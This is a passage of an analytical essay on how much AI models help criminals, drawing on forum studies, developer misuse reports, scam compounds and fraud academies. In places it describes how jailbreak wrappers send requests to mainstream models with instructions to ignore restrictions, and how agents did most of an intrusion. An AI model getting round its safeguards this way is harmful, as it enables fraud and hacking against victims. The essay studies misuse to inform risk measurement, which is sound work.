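One objection is that the seller is responsible for the harm in the complement case. The seller chose to build a criminal product on the model, and a test of the model should not include that choice. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a version of this argument. When someone asks a model to write a phishing email, the request covers only an ordinary email, because the malicious part is in the link or attachment. The paper concludes that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

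This is a good argument about where to put defences, but it does not make the total effect any smaller. In the complement case, 30% succeed after the release. Without the model, 10% would succeed, and without any packages, 4% would. The model therefore adds 20 points and the packages add 26. These contributions sum to 46 points, although success is only 28 points higher than with neither, because much of the gain requires both and is counted in each contribution.

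Epidemiologists often attribute the same death to more than one cause. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths due to smoking, alcohol, high body weight, a diet low in fruit, and chewing tobacco, and the shares add up to 115.8%. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* notes that one factor can also work through another, as fruit partly does through fibre. Smoking is still harmful even though some of the people who smoked also drank. Similarly, blaming the seller does not reduce the effect of the model's release.

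Legal and moral responsibility is a separate matter, and a seller who sets out to help criminals may well deserve most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, since they profit from beneficial uses. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others further downstream. The total effect helps in deciding where to apply a measure because it is the most that a measure at the level of the model could prevent.

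The objection is stronger when sellers have other models to choose from. If they could build the same package with an existing open-weight model, withholding the new one would prevent little. The relevant quantity is what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the increase over existing models and other technology. The total effect already includes this comparison, provided that "without the model" means the other models are still available.

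### Whether web access already covers it

An ordinary trial already measures part of the fixed-package effect, because a control group with a search engine can read tutorials, watch recorded lessons and perhaps download tools. In the Active Site laboratory trial, for example, both arms could watch free videos.

Online tutorials on the task can help both arms of a trial, while tutorials on getting good work out of an AI model help only the people who have one. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes a randomized study of workplace training, treats using AI well as a separate skill and argues that it determines how well employees turn access to AI into better performance. The study's control condition includes manuals, articles, recorded training and discussion with peers, so readers know what the AI is being compared with.

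The web also changes after a model is released, as people write guides to the model and build tools on it. These don't exist yet when researchers test an unreleased model, so web access during the test cannot turn the fixed-package effect into the total effect.

Repeating the trial for each new model can still miss a large cumulative change. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues about a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually shifting reference point hides such a change. Suppose that each of four successive models raises success by 3 points over packages built on the previous model. Each trial measures a 3-point increase, although success has risen by 12 points in total.

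The rules that keep AI-made work away from the control arm make a trial valid for measuring the effect on individual users, but they also remove part of the total effect. Outside the trial, sharing extends the model's effect to people who never use it.

### Whether stronger models make intermediaries unnecessary

All this may soon be out of date. A capable enough model could explain the task, write the tool, run it and fix the mistakes, so a novice would not need a tutor or a toolmaker.

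Evidence for this is growing in hacking. In the RAND retest, a commercial agent solved challenges that people with chatbots had almost never completed. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a criminal who used AI agents to attack more than 100 companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's account of that report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Some sellers of criminal labour also seem to expect AI to take work away from them. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes an analysis of underground forums by the security company Sophos, which found hackers who feared this.

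However, intermediaries may change what they sell instead of disappearing. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users no longer stand out by technical skill but by orchestration, meaning how they organise AI systems to work together. Someone good at orchestration can sell that skill. The sample contains only people the company caught, so it may miss careful professionals and customers who reached a model through someone else's service.

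Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures for cybercrime. In the modest one, "Vibercrime", coding assistants make cybercrime easier to get into but leave the business largely unchanged. In the extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", agents do most of a gang's work, and someone could sell a "crime-gang-in-a-box" on forums as a source of passive income. Even then, Hughes and colleagues expect some human labour to remain because tools break and defenders respond. Their data, which end in 2025, looked more like growth in crime-as-a-service than a break with it. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the trade continues. In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) reported in October that criminals were increasingly sharing tools, prompts and access instead of developing their own AI.

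A more capable model may also refuse more reliably or require identity checks, which makes a supplier of access more useful. Novices may still need help with physical work.

Suppose, though, that the objection is right and a new model alone takes novices to 30%, with no package able to improve on that. The treatment arm of an isolated trial would then be realistic, but the control arm would not, because people without the model would still use the old package. In the complement case, the trial would find a rise from 2% to 30%, or 28 points, while the real rise would be from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. The same trial design that understated the effect of a weak model would overstate the effect of a strong one. Stronger models make it less important to give packages to the treatment arm, but the control arm still needs them.

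### Fraudulent and useless packages

Many criminal products are probably bad. If sellers mostly cheat their customers, the 30% in the complement case is a fantasy.

The estimate should average over all buyers, including those who were cheated. Suppose that 60% of the new packages are worthless and that the 10% success rate for the old package already accounts for fraud. If cheated buyers use the model alone, 14.4% of all buyers succeed (40% of them at a rate of 30% and the rest at 4%), and the total effect falls from 20 points to 4.4. If they return to the old package and use it with the model, 21.6% succeed and the total effect is 11.6 points. Fraud can thus remove most of the effect, and an estimate that assumes every package works would then be far too high.

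Fraud also weakens the argument that existing products can substitute for the model. An older package that doesn't work, despite the seller's claims, is no substitute, so a trial should not give its control arm a working tool if most real customers would have received a broken one. The share of bad products can change as buyers warn one another and sellers build reputations. Ordinary commercial software mostly avoids this problem because its makers want to keep their lawful customers.

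### Questions that show which case applies

1. What would offenders use if nobody released this model? If a working product already does the job, a control arm without it makes the model look more useful than it is.
2. Would the package be worth anything without a model? A collection of prompts would not, so it can only be a complement. A finished program would, so it may be a substitute.
3. Where do people who already have the package still fail? If they fail at steps the model can help with, expect the two together to do better than a trial of the model alone suggests. If they fail for lack of money, materials or a partner, the model may add little.
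4. Could sellers build something with this model that they could not build with the models already available? If they could, a trial with today's packages will miss it. If not, the fixed-package effect may be close to the total effect.
5. Can customers use the new package without the model? If they can, check that researchers who were after the total effect did not give it to both arms.
6. Who would try that does not try now, and how good would they be? Without an answer, a success rate cannot become an estimate of the number of crimes.
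7. What share of buyers get something that works, and what do the others do next?

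## What malware and hacking markets show

Hacking looks like the clearest example of the substitute case, because criminals were selling finished tools to unskilled customers long before chatbots existed. Hughes and colleagues trace how this trade developed from the 1980s and early 1990s, when hackers were few and skilled and built their own tools. The web then brought in beginners, who started out with programs that other people had written, often without understanding them. Developers first sold these programs and later sold help with them. Once the tools became more standard, developers rented out both as a service, so a customer could simply pay for an attack. Groups also specialised, for example in breaking into systems or renting out networks of infected computers, and some employed low-paid staff with almost no technical skill.

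Programming is a smaller part of cybercrime than most hacking trials suggest. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminal businesses depend more on administration, such as dealing with customers and cashing out the proceeds. A novice who buys all their tools may no longer need a model to teach them programming, but could still benefit from one that handles the administration. A trial that scores only technical steps would miss this benefit.

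### What people said on public forums

Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied how criminals were using AI by searching more than 100 million archived posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They kept whole threads so that they could read each reply in context. They dropped threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

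They analysed these threads partly by computer and partly by reading. A topic model, a program that groups similar texts, sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. The AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month. But when the researchers checked the model against six boards devoted to AI, it had not assigned 43.7% of the threads to any topic, so the low counts are partly due to the method.

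The researchers also read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The flagged threads were longer and more detailed than the others, but reading only those would have been misleading, because they were mostly about coding and most of the AI use on the forums was for something else. The language model also labelled 106 threads as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but the researchers found that labels this specific were almost always wrong, so the figure is not a reliable count of uplift.

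Forum members still relied mainly on ready-made scripts for malware and other hacking tools. Developers sold these scripts, or gave them away once they had become less effective. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using AI to learn or to build a working tool. They also found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

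People who could already program did benefit, mainly by saving time on ordinary work. One forum user spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails, none of which did quite what they wanted, before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of the success stories came from lawful jobs or hobby projects. Skilled users mostly used a chatbot instead of searching for error messages and other information, and they spent some of the time they saved checking and correcting its code.

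Forum members were comparing AI with everything they already had, including scripts, guides and help from one another. Their posts are therefore closer to evidence about the fixed-package effect than a trial would be if its control group had only a search engine. But the posts are self-reports, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people are bad at judging changes in their own productivity.

The researchers use "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise as free of refusals and often claim to have trained on hacking material. Until late 2024, new ones appeared on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but rarely described using the products successfully. Those who tried them complained that the code was unusable without a lot of expert guidance. When one widely reported product closed, people who said they were its developers wrote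 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Hughes and colleagues think much of this talk was a way of taking part in hacker culture, like buying hacking gadgets and never using them. If so, the attention a product gets on forums is weak evidence of what it can do.

The researchers conclude that refusals add enough effort and delay to hold back large-scale use, especially by beginners, though they do not stop a determined person. As jailbreaks for mainstream models became short-lived, some users switched to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working because the developer cannot update the user's copy. These models were slower, less useful and demanding to run. A trial with refusals switched off therefore gives its novices help that real novices struggled to get.

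Learning also remained social, and members complained about posts that chatbots had written. A chatbot may explain a technique without motivating a beginner to keep practising it. A trial could miss this because researchers supply some of the motivation when they recruit participants and schedule their sessions.

### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The increase does not measure how much AI use grew, because the search terms include general words such as "model" and "prompt". The researchers fitted a new topic model and read 575 threads, far fewer than for the earlier period. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the study passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, so that review cannot have covered the whole extension.

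From January, many forum members took up coding assistants, especially Claude, just as the legal software industry was doing. They mostly used them for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they could not get anything useful from the assistants, and more people complained about AI-written code that had become hard to maintain. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then found they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted coding had become normal but worked well only for people who already had skills.

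Beginners' complaints are better evidence than silence would be, because they show that novices tried the tools and ran into trouble. But beginners who succeed have less reason to post. A person who builds a working program but makes no money from it has also gained an ability, and an uplift study should count that ability if the program is harmful.

People in these markets began to trade AI expertise. Hughes and colleagues saw people advertising and requesting AI "skills". *AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, reports that since January 2026 more forum members had been offering to hire, or work with, specialists who could run AI for them. This resembles the stage of crime-as-a-service when people began to sell help with hard-to-use tools, before they rented out the whole service.

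The trade in skills also weakens one of the arguments from the 2025 data. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would run criminal infrastructure, and they reasoned that one would have appeared by then if AI were changing the business much. The trade in skills is a step towards such a market, though not quite the same thing.

Fraud grew too, with more sellers offering fake access to Claude or fake upgrades. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' login details, then sold them to other resellers. An estimate of Claude's effect based on sales of access would have wrongly counted these customers as Claude users.

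### What the forums leave out

The forums in the archive are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about invitation-only groups or serious organised crime. Discord and Telegram are largely missing. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have spread to the forums, which are still large, active markets. The gap is considerable, at least for advertising. According to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, sales of AI tools made for cybercrime are overwhelmingly concentrated on messaging platforms such as Telegram and in open-source infrastructure. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, so it benefits when companies worry about such tools, but it also monitors channels missing from the forum study.

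Most people who visit a forum also post very little. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,761 accounts in fraud communities on a large darknet forum. It sorted nine communities into six stages of a fraud, from technical preparation to laundering the money. The 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages wrote 48.4% of the content. The other users wrote a median of two posts or comments, over less than a day. A beginner who asked one question and then succeeded would look the same in this data as one who gave up.

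The study is also an independent check on where people talk about AI. Sundriyal and colleagues searched 373,024 posts and comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, for 32 AI-related expressions and found matches in only 1,102 (0.30%). Of these, 62% were in the hacking community, while three were in the bank fraud community and five in the money laundering community. The monthly number of matches rose twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT.

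Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating the communities where people build knowledge. "Saturating" is a strong word, since AI comes up in only 1.04% of the content even in the hacking community. The Cambridge-led study found that criminals used AI mainly for low-level fraud and other schemes for making quick money, so the concentration of AI discussion in the hacking community doesn't mean that hacking is their main use.

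The near-absence of AI from the other communities is therefore hard to interpret. Fraudsters may not use it, or they may use it without mentioning it, since someone who has a chatbot write a message to a victim has no need to say so on a forum. The researchers also presume that in some of these communities the real business happens in private messages.

Even a fall in discussion can mean either that AI works for a task or that it doesn't. Hughes and colleagues found that forum threads about writing web articles with AI peaked early and then declined. They suggest that the methods had started to work, so people no longer needed to discuss them. For hacking, however, they take the lack of discussion as a sign that AI was not much use. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable, because people reported successes with articles before they went quiet but never reported many with hacking.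 But a lack of discussion becomes weaker evidence that AI isn't useful as the tools improve, because people have less to discuss about an agent that needs little help.

Writing about criminal AI in general, Flashpoint (2026) says that criminals have moved beyond public troubleshooting and that by the first half of 2026 ready-made AI tools trained for cybercrime were widely available to run on one's own computer. But the complaints that Hughes and colleagues found in the same months suggest that many beginners were still troubleshooting.

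### The trade in criminal AI products

A smaller forum study found a more active trade in criminal AI products. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes an analysis of 163 threads on 21 forums between January and July 2025, containing 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. Fifty of the threads were about selling, requesting or reviewing these products. WormGPT accounted for 26% of the product mentions and FraudGPT for 18%.

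Many of these products were wrappers, which pass a customer's request to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak. Forum members argued about the products' quality and worried that sellers were recording what customers typed. Some sellers offered to host a model for clients without the equipment, and recruitment posts offered hourly help setting models up. Most trials study novices who work alone, without this kind of paid help.

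The study describes a busy market, but its results are closer to those of the Cambridge-led team than that description suggests. Hughes and colleagues cite it as finding very little successful use of custom-made Dark AI, in line with their own results. The study's co-author Benoît Dupont, a criminologist, told Help Net Security that advertising does not mean adoption. He expects criminals to benefit from AI sooner in scams than in malware, partly because individuals have less AI-based protection than organisations do.

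WormGPT shows why it is hard to count products by name. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the original appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open-source model. It closed after a journalist identified its creator, but other sellers kept using the name. The security company Cato Networks examined two later products of this type and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's Mixtral, with added instructions to ignore the usual restrictions. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) states that the newer versions share no code with the original. A researcher giving trial participants "WormGPT" would therefore have to specify the underlying model.

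In an older study, which Hughes and colleagues summarise, Lin and colleagues traced 212 malicious AI services to eight underlying models. They used the services to produce malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, then tested the emails and websites on people recruited online. The code included basic working attacks, so not all of these products were fraudulent. But this work dates from 2023, and the models and their safeguards have changed too much since then for the results to describe today's products.

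Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, monitored Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets. Its count of posts about AI tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). Stolen or jailbroken AI accounts were the largest and cheapest category.

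A 39-fold increase in two months may reflect real growth, but it is not a 39-fold increase in capability. One seller can post the same advertisement many times, and Flashpoint describes heavy spamming on the platforms where these tools are sold. Halcyon itself found that some sellers using the WormGPT name take the money and deliver nothing. To interpret the count, readers would need to know how many distinct sellers there were, what share of the products work, and whether Halcyon was watching the same channels in both months.

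Halcyon's commercial interest justifies asking for these details but not dismissing its count. Other security companies have the same interest and still describe a patchy market. Rapid7 reports subscriptions and customer support but calls the market volatile and full of hype, with some useful services and others that only resell public models at inflated prices. Check Point Research (2026) describes criminals' adoption of AI in January and February 2026 as widespread but uneven. These qualifications deserve some weight because a company that sells protection gains little by playing down a threat.

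### What AI developers see

Unlike forum researchers, AI developers can see what people ask their models to do. In August 2025, Anthropic described the ransomware seller whose packages were given earlier as an example of a mediator. The seller was based in the United Kingdom and had been active on dark web forums since at least January 2025. Besides ransomware, the seller offered a kit for managing victims and a tool for hiding programs from security software. The products became more sophisticated as the seller kept giving Claude new directions.

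Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or debugged the more complex parts without Claude. If so, someone with little skill used AI to become an intermediary, which goes against the general pattern on the forums. But Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from the conversations, and a competent programmer in a hurry may also leave everything to a model. Anthropic does not report the number of buyers or victims.

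The case shows how forum studies could miss a product that was only possible because of a chatbot, even if they recorded every failed attempt to use one. Buyers want ransomware that works and may not care how the seller made it. If the seller's advertisements did not mention AI, a search for AI-related words would not have found them.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers more ambitious operations, many of which used AI agents. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access to AI models. An extortion group used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

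The attacks used familiar methods, and people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. But one person could do more than before, which is why Anthropic thinks state-backed hackers have lost their advantage over individuals. Some operators used publicly available software for managing hacking agents, so they did not have to build their own. Like the commercial agent in the RAND retest, this software is an intermediary that people can get without a criminal seller.

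These cases suggest that AI does more than save skilled people some time. They differ from the forum study's findings partly because of selection. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse, while the forum study mostly covers ordinary members of open communities. Hughes and colleagues knew of some widely reported attacks but saw no evidence, up to mid-2026, that AI had disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime as a whole. Both accounts can be accurate if a few capable people have gained a great deal and most others have not.

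The cases are also weaker evidence about novices than about people with some skill. In one espionage group, two members were studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company. In this report, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, but individual cases offer no comparison without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 14 organisations the activist would have broken into with older tools.

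Other companies' reports also point to increased productivity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were using AI in the last quarter of 2025 to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* likewise describes faster operations but no fundamental transformation. SentinelOne, which sells security software, warns that most of what analysts know about attackers' use of language models comes from the models' developers, and that analysts can easily read too much into a few cases. Developers also have an interest in what they report, since an account of a disrupted attack advertises both the model's power and the company's vigilance.

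### Advertisements, use and harm

Much of the disagreement comes from treating advertisements, use and harm as the same measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 sellers post 1,000 advertisements for AI hacking tools. Twenty of the sellers deliver a working product to a total of 400 customers, and 100 of those customers use it to commit a crime. If 90 of the 100 could have committed the same crime with an older tool, the products cause 10 additional crimes. If no older tool existed, they cause 100, even though the advertisements and the use are the same.

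| Measure | What can make it too high | What can make it too low | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements for AI tools, access or labour | Repeated posts, frauds, old products under new names | Private sales, sellers who do not mention AI | Growth in 2026, by an uncertain amount |
| Use of AI by offenders | Counting curiosity or legal programming as crime | Closed groups, people who do not discuss their methods | Common among people with skills; many beginners try, but few report success |
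| Harm that would not have happened without AI | Counting every crime that involved AI | Unreported crimes, victims who do not notice the AI | Serious individual cases, but no reliable estimate of the total |

Halcyon's own figures show that AI advertisements can increase without a matching increase in harm. After the jump in AI advertisements early in the year, the company counted 1,988 publicly claimed ransomware attacks in the second quarter of 2026. *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this was 5.7% fewer than in the previous quarter, even though Halcyon found that attackers were using AI more widely.

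The fall does not show that the advertised tools were useless. They may take time to have an effect, many of them are not for ransomware, and the count includes only attacks that gangs chose to announce. CSO Online also cites a separate estimate that ransomware became 39% more profitable between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, because police action, companies' defences and victims' willingness to pay can all change at the same time.

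Official statistics have a similar problem. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 that show more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud and over $893 million in reported losses. The figures include crimes that would have happened without AI, and they may leave out cases where victims never realised AI was involved.

The evidence on use is the most helpful for designing a trial. It gives a good reason to let novices in the control arm of a hacking study download ready-made tools, as real beginners do. It also gives a reason to test what a skilled person can build for others with current agents, since skilled people have gained the most and some sell what they make. But the evidence doesn't provide a multiplier for converting a trial's result into an estimate of additional crimes. Counts of advertisements are especially unsuitable for this, because they include sellers who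 deliver nothing and omit those who never mention AI.

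## What scam networks and their training show

The criminologist Benoît Dupont expects criminals to benefit from AI sooner in scams than in malware. If he is right, fraud should show most clearly how people package AI for one another. But fraud is harder to test than hacking. A hacking exercise can end when the program works, whereas a scam requires finding a target, building a false identity, keeping a conversation going, passing identity checks and moving the money. Often a different person does each job.

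### How a fraud divides into jobs

Scam centres in Southeast Asia outsource much of this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *$40bn Southeast Asian Scam Sector Growing “Like a Cancer”* summarises a 2025 report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which found that the centres depend on money launderers, human traffickers, data brokers and a growing number of other specialists. In July 2026 UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, compared the networks to corporate franchises whose specialised departments use shared services, according to a Reuters article by McPherson.

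Criminals have used AI for most of these jobs. Anthropic (2025) describes one criminal who used Claude to sort stolen data and profile potential victims, another who used it to maintain an invitation-only shop for stolen payment cards, and a third who used it to set up a service supplying synthetic identities. Customers of the shop and the identity service did not need to use Claude themselves.

| Job | What AI tools make easier | What human intermediaries supply |
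| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding targets | Sorting stolen data, profiling likely victims | Lists from data brokers |
| Building a false identity | Profile pictures, code for fake apps | Scam kits, ready-made investment apps |
| Conversation | Drafting, translation, face-swapping, voice cloning | Playbooks, mentors, staff for live calls |
| Passing identity checks | Pictures of documents that do not exist | Forgers and document services |
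| Moving money | Software for criminal shops, otherwise little evidence | Launderers and marketplaces |

A trial that tests only one job can give the wrong answer about the whole fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang holds 1,000 conversations a month by hand and 2% of the targets pay, so it gets 20 victims. With a chatbot it holds 10,000 conversations, but only 1% of the targets pay because the chatbot is less persuasive, so it gets 100 victims. A trial that measured success per conversation would show that AI had halved the gang's performance, although the number of victims had risen fivefold.

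The other jobs in a scam can also limit the gain from a chatbot. If the gang's bank accounts can receive only 60 payments a month before the banks notice, the chatbot can raise the number of victims only to 60 a month. If the gang could then buy cheap forged documents to open more accounts, the same chatbot would become more profitable.

### What the Yahoo Boys channels taught and sold

"Yahoo Boys" are networks of West African fraudsters, often young men, best known for romance scams and for emails from a supposed Nigerian prince. Open Measures, a company that makes tools for tracking harmful content online, examined their Telegram channels in *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* (October 2026).

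To exclude other criminal marketplaces, the researchers kept only channels and groups with "yahoo" in their names, then collected everything posted there since the start of 2026. Most of the relevant posts came from a handful of channels. The study names four, with a combined 6,629 posts on all subjects, not just AI. The researchers kept one of the four even though it no longer had "yahoo" in its name, because its posts explicitly stated the affiliation.

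Users discussed generative AI models, face-swapping and voice cloning as ways to make their scams more convincing. Some group leaders offered subscribers "VIP classes" and "AI tools packages". A subscriber could get both instruction and tools from the same person, without having to work out which AI products suit a romance scam.

A trial of a lone novice with a chatbot would miss any skill that the classes add. It could also miss an increase in attempts, because a leader can offer the same class to every subscriber at once. But the study can't show that the classes added skill or increased attempts. All four channels are one-way broadcasts, so subscribers can't reply there to say that a tool failed or a class was useless. Such complaints were some of the best evidence about beginners on the hacking forums. Open Measures also acknowledges that its findings cover only part of what Yahoo Boys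 do on Telegram. The name filter would have missed channels that hide their purpose.

### Fraud academies

Some West African fraudsters learn in person at training centres called "hustle kingdoms". *Pathways, pressure, and profit* (2025) is the first empirical study of one. It draws on field notes, informal conversations with officials, and the case files of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, which had secured the conviction of the centre's proprietor and students.

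The recruits were young men, mostly aged 16 to 23, who came through friends, family and acquaintances, according to the University of the Western Cape. Many had only a secondary education and were unemployed or badly paid. The academy gave them food, shelter and training in techniques such as romance scams. The historical study *From business centres to hustle kingdoms* (2025) describes the academies' teaching as a combination of structured lessons, peer support and mentorship. The University of Portsmouth's *Hustle academies* describes a strict hierarchy during training that tends to dissolve once members graduate.

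This is far more help than participants get in any of the uplift studies described earlier. A recruit lives with people who can correct a badly worded message while the victim is still waiting for an answer. Recruits also have less freedom to give up. In Spill's *Forced labour in west African cybercrime academies*, a researcher describes control, pressure and exploitation inside one Nigerian academy and concludes that taking part is not always a free choice. The account is based on conviction files, conversations with three officers and observation of the proceedings against all 12 defendants. Volunteers in a trial can stop when they lose interest, so a trial may underestimate how long real trainees keep trying.

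None of this shows that AI made the academies more effective. West African fraudsters were running email and romance scams long before chatbots existed, and the academies' basic method (a house, a teacher and a group of recruits) does not require a language model. The academies are therefore better evidence about the control arm, or what people can do without a model, than about AI's effect. The relevant question is what a model adds for people who already have a mentor, a script and colleagues to copy from.

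The answer probably differs between jobs. A mentor can already supply a persuasive opening message, so a chatbot that writes one may add little. But no mentor can give a recruit another person's face on a video call, so face-swapping software could complement the training. A chatbot might also let one mentor supervise more recruits. The academy would then produce more fraudsters without making any of them more skilled, which a trial of individual skill would not detect.

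The evidence has limits. Prosecutors collect what they need for a conviction, which may not include how well the students learned or how much they later earned. The Commission also took part in the research, according to the University of the Western Cape. This gave the researchers unusual access, but academies that the police never found may be better run.

### Courses that teach fraud, and frauds that pose as courses

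An advertisement for a fraud class may come from someone who teaches fraud or from someone who is defrauding the students. People who buy a fake class are victims, and counting them as newly trained fraudsters would overstate the risk.

How a seller of training earns money is a clue to whether the training works. An operator who houses and feeds recruits probably loses money unless they start earning, and so has a reason to teach them something that works (or to coerce them). Someone who takes a fee in advance gets paid whether or not the training works. Charging in advance doesn't prove that a course is fake, since honest teachers do too.

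What the students do afterwards is more informative. In the hustle kingdom case, the students were convicted along with the proprietor, which suggests that the academy did more than take their money. For the "VIP classes" on Telegram, the published evidence is the offer itself. There seems to be no reliable count of how many such courses are genuine.

Real courses can fail too. The method may have stopped working by the time the seller decides to teach it, or the student may learn to write good messages but have no way to receive the money. The second problem resembles what Hughes and colleagues saw on cybercrime forums, where people finished a project with AI and then could not make money from it. As with buyers of packages, a risk estimate should average over all students, not just the successful ones in the seller's advertisements.

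### How scam compounds get their tools and staff

Scam compounds are large sites, many of them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where workers defraud people online. Some of the workers are victims of trafficking. The compounds rely on what UNODC calls a "criminal service infrastructure". According to the Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), this includes cryptocurrency, private messaging platforms, and generative AI for phishing messages and for live deepfake video and voice calls. Crime syndicates also increasingly sell fraud tools to others, according to *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) from UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute.

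Much of this trade runs through online marketplaces. UNODC's 2025 report describes a Cambodian platform where criminals could obtain fraud tools and launder money, and OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* cites an estimate of more than $24 billion in transactions over four years. That sum is a poor measure of demand for AI because it includes laundering and everything else on the platform. Specialist vendors were already developing scam kits, fraudulent investment apps and deepfake software by 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Southeast Asian criminal groups run amok on Telegram, UN says*. The article also reports that deepfake-related crime in the region rose by 1,530% between 2022 and 2023, though a percentage this large usually means the starting number was small.

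There is much less evidence about how compounds train people to use these tools. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described written playbooks and daily use of AI, but not a curriculum that a researcher could reproduce. *The Dark Side of Southeast Asia's Tech Boom*, the compliance company Comsure's summary of the 2025 UN report, mentions Chinese nationals training local accomplices in Nigeria. If such training is widespread, methods from the compounds could reach the Yahoo Boys and the academies, but one line in a summary is not enough to show that it is.

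An ordinary trial could miss some of the ways AI helps scam networks, such as translation. The Associated Press reports that AI translation lets the networks target people in many languages at once. A compound no longer needs a Japanese speaker to defraud someone in Japan, so each worker can do a job they couldn't do before, and the compound can approach more people. Researchers who recruit participants fluent in the target's language would see neither benefit.

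The workers' circumstances also affect the number of attempts. In a compound, managers decide how many people each worker contacts, and they can raise that quota when software saves time. UNODC reports that police raids have pushed some centres into villas and other smaller sites without stopping the operations. Smaller groups may have more reason to rent services that a large compound could provide for itself.

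Two widely quoted figures do not show how much AI adds to scams. McPherson reports a UNODC estimate that scams in Australia, New Zealand, and East and Southeast Asia caused losses of at least $88.3 billion in 2025, and perhaps as much as $114.1 billion, but this includes scams both with and without AI. According to INTERPOL (2026), AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. This ratio is not necessarily a measure of uplift, because the gangs that use AI may already have been richer and better organised. Profit can also rise because a gang employs fewer people, even if it defrauds no additional victims.

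AI was also only part of an older change. In its previous assessment, INTERPOL (2024) attributed the spread of professional fraud by people without advanced skills to language models and cryptocurrency combined with rented phishing and ransomware services. Those services would still have been available without the language models.

### OnlyFake: from a week's work to a $15 purchase

A court case and an interview with the operator of a forgery website show how one of the five jobs, passing identity checks, went from a difficult task to a cheap service. Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, ran OnlyFake, which sold pictures of identity documents. In *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in November, he says he started by editing scans of passports by hand, and a single good forgery could take up to a week. He then made templates, which were faster but still slow,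 and then a website that filled in the customer's details automatically. He added generative AI only after the site existed.

For about $15, customers of the site could order an image of a fake ID that looked like a scan or a photograph of the document lying on a table. The site claimed to use "neural networks" when 404 Media first investigated it in 2024, and *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* confirmed that it produced documents almost instantly. 404 Media's *Inside a Fraud Factory* reports that a reporter also used one of the images to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check, though that doesn't show how often the images worked.

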